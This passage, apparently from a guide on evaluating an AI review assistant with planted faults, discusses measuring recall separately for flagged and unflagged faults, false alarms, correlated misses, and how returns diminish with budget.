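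The team should report recall separately for faults the assistant pointed out and faults it missed. Suppose unaided reviewers catch 70% of both kinds. The assistant points out 225 of the 300 faults, and reviewers using it catch 90% of those but only 50% of the other 75. Average recall rises from 70% to 80%, but recall on the faults the assistant missed falls by 20 points. With 75 such faults in each group, the estimate of that fall is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the test can show a serious problem but not measure it well. The team should also compare false alarms, because an assistant can raise recall just by making reviewers flag more.

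Having two people review each planted fault separately costs another $750 per group and measures how often both miss the same fault. If the assistant in this example were the only thing the two reviewers had in common, both would miss about 21 of the 300 faults, compared with 12 if their misses were unrelated.

A pilot at one level of spending can't show how quickly returns diminish. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts with planted errors and could look up a limited number of figures. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, but anyone who had tested only three lookups would not have known how many more errors the next six would catch. The review team should likewise test its plans for both $50,000 and $100,000, because on the example's figures the assistant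 is worth buying only with the larger budget.
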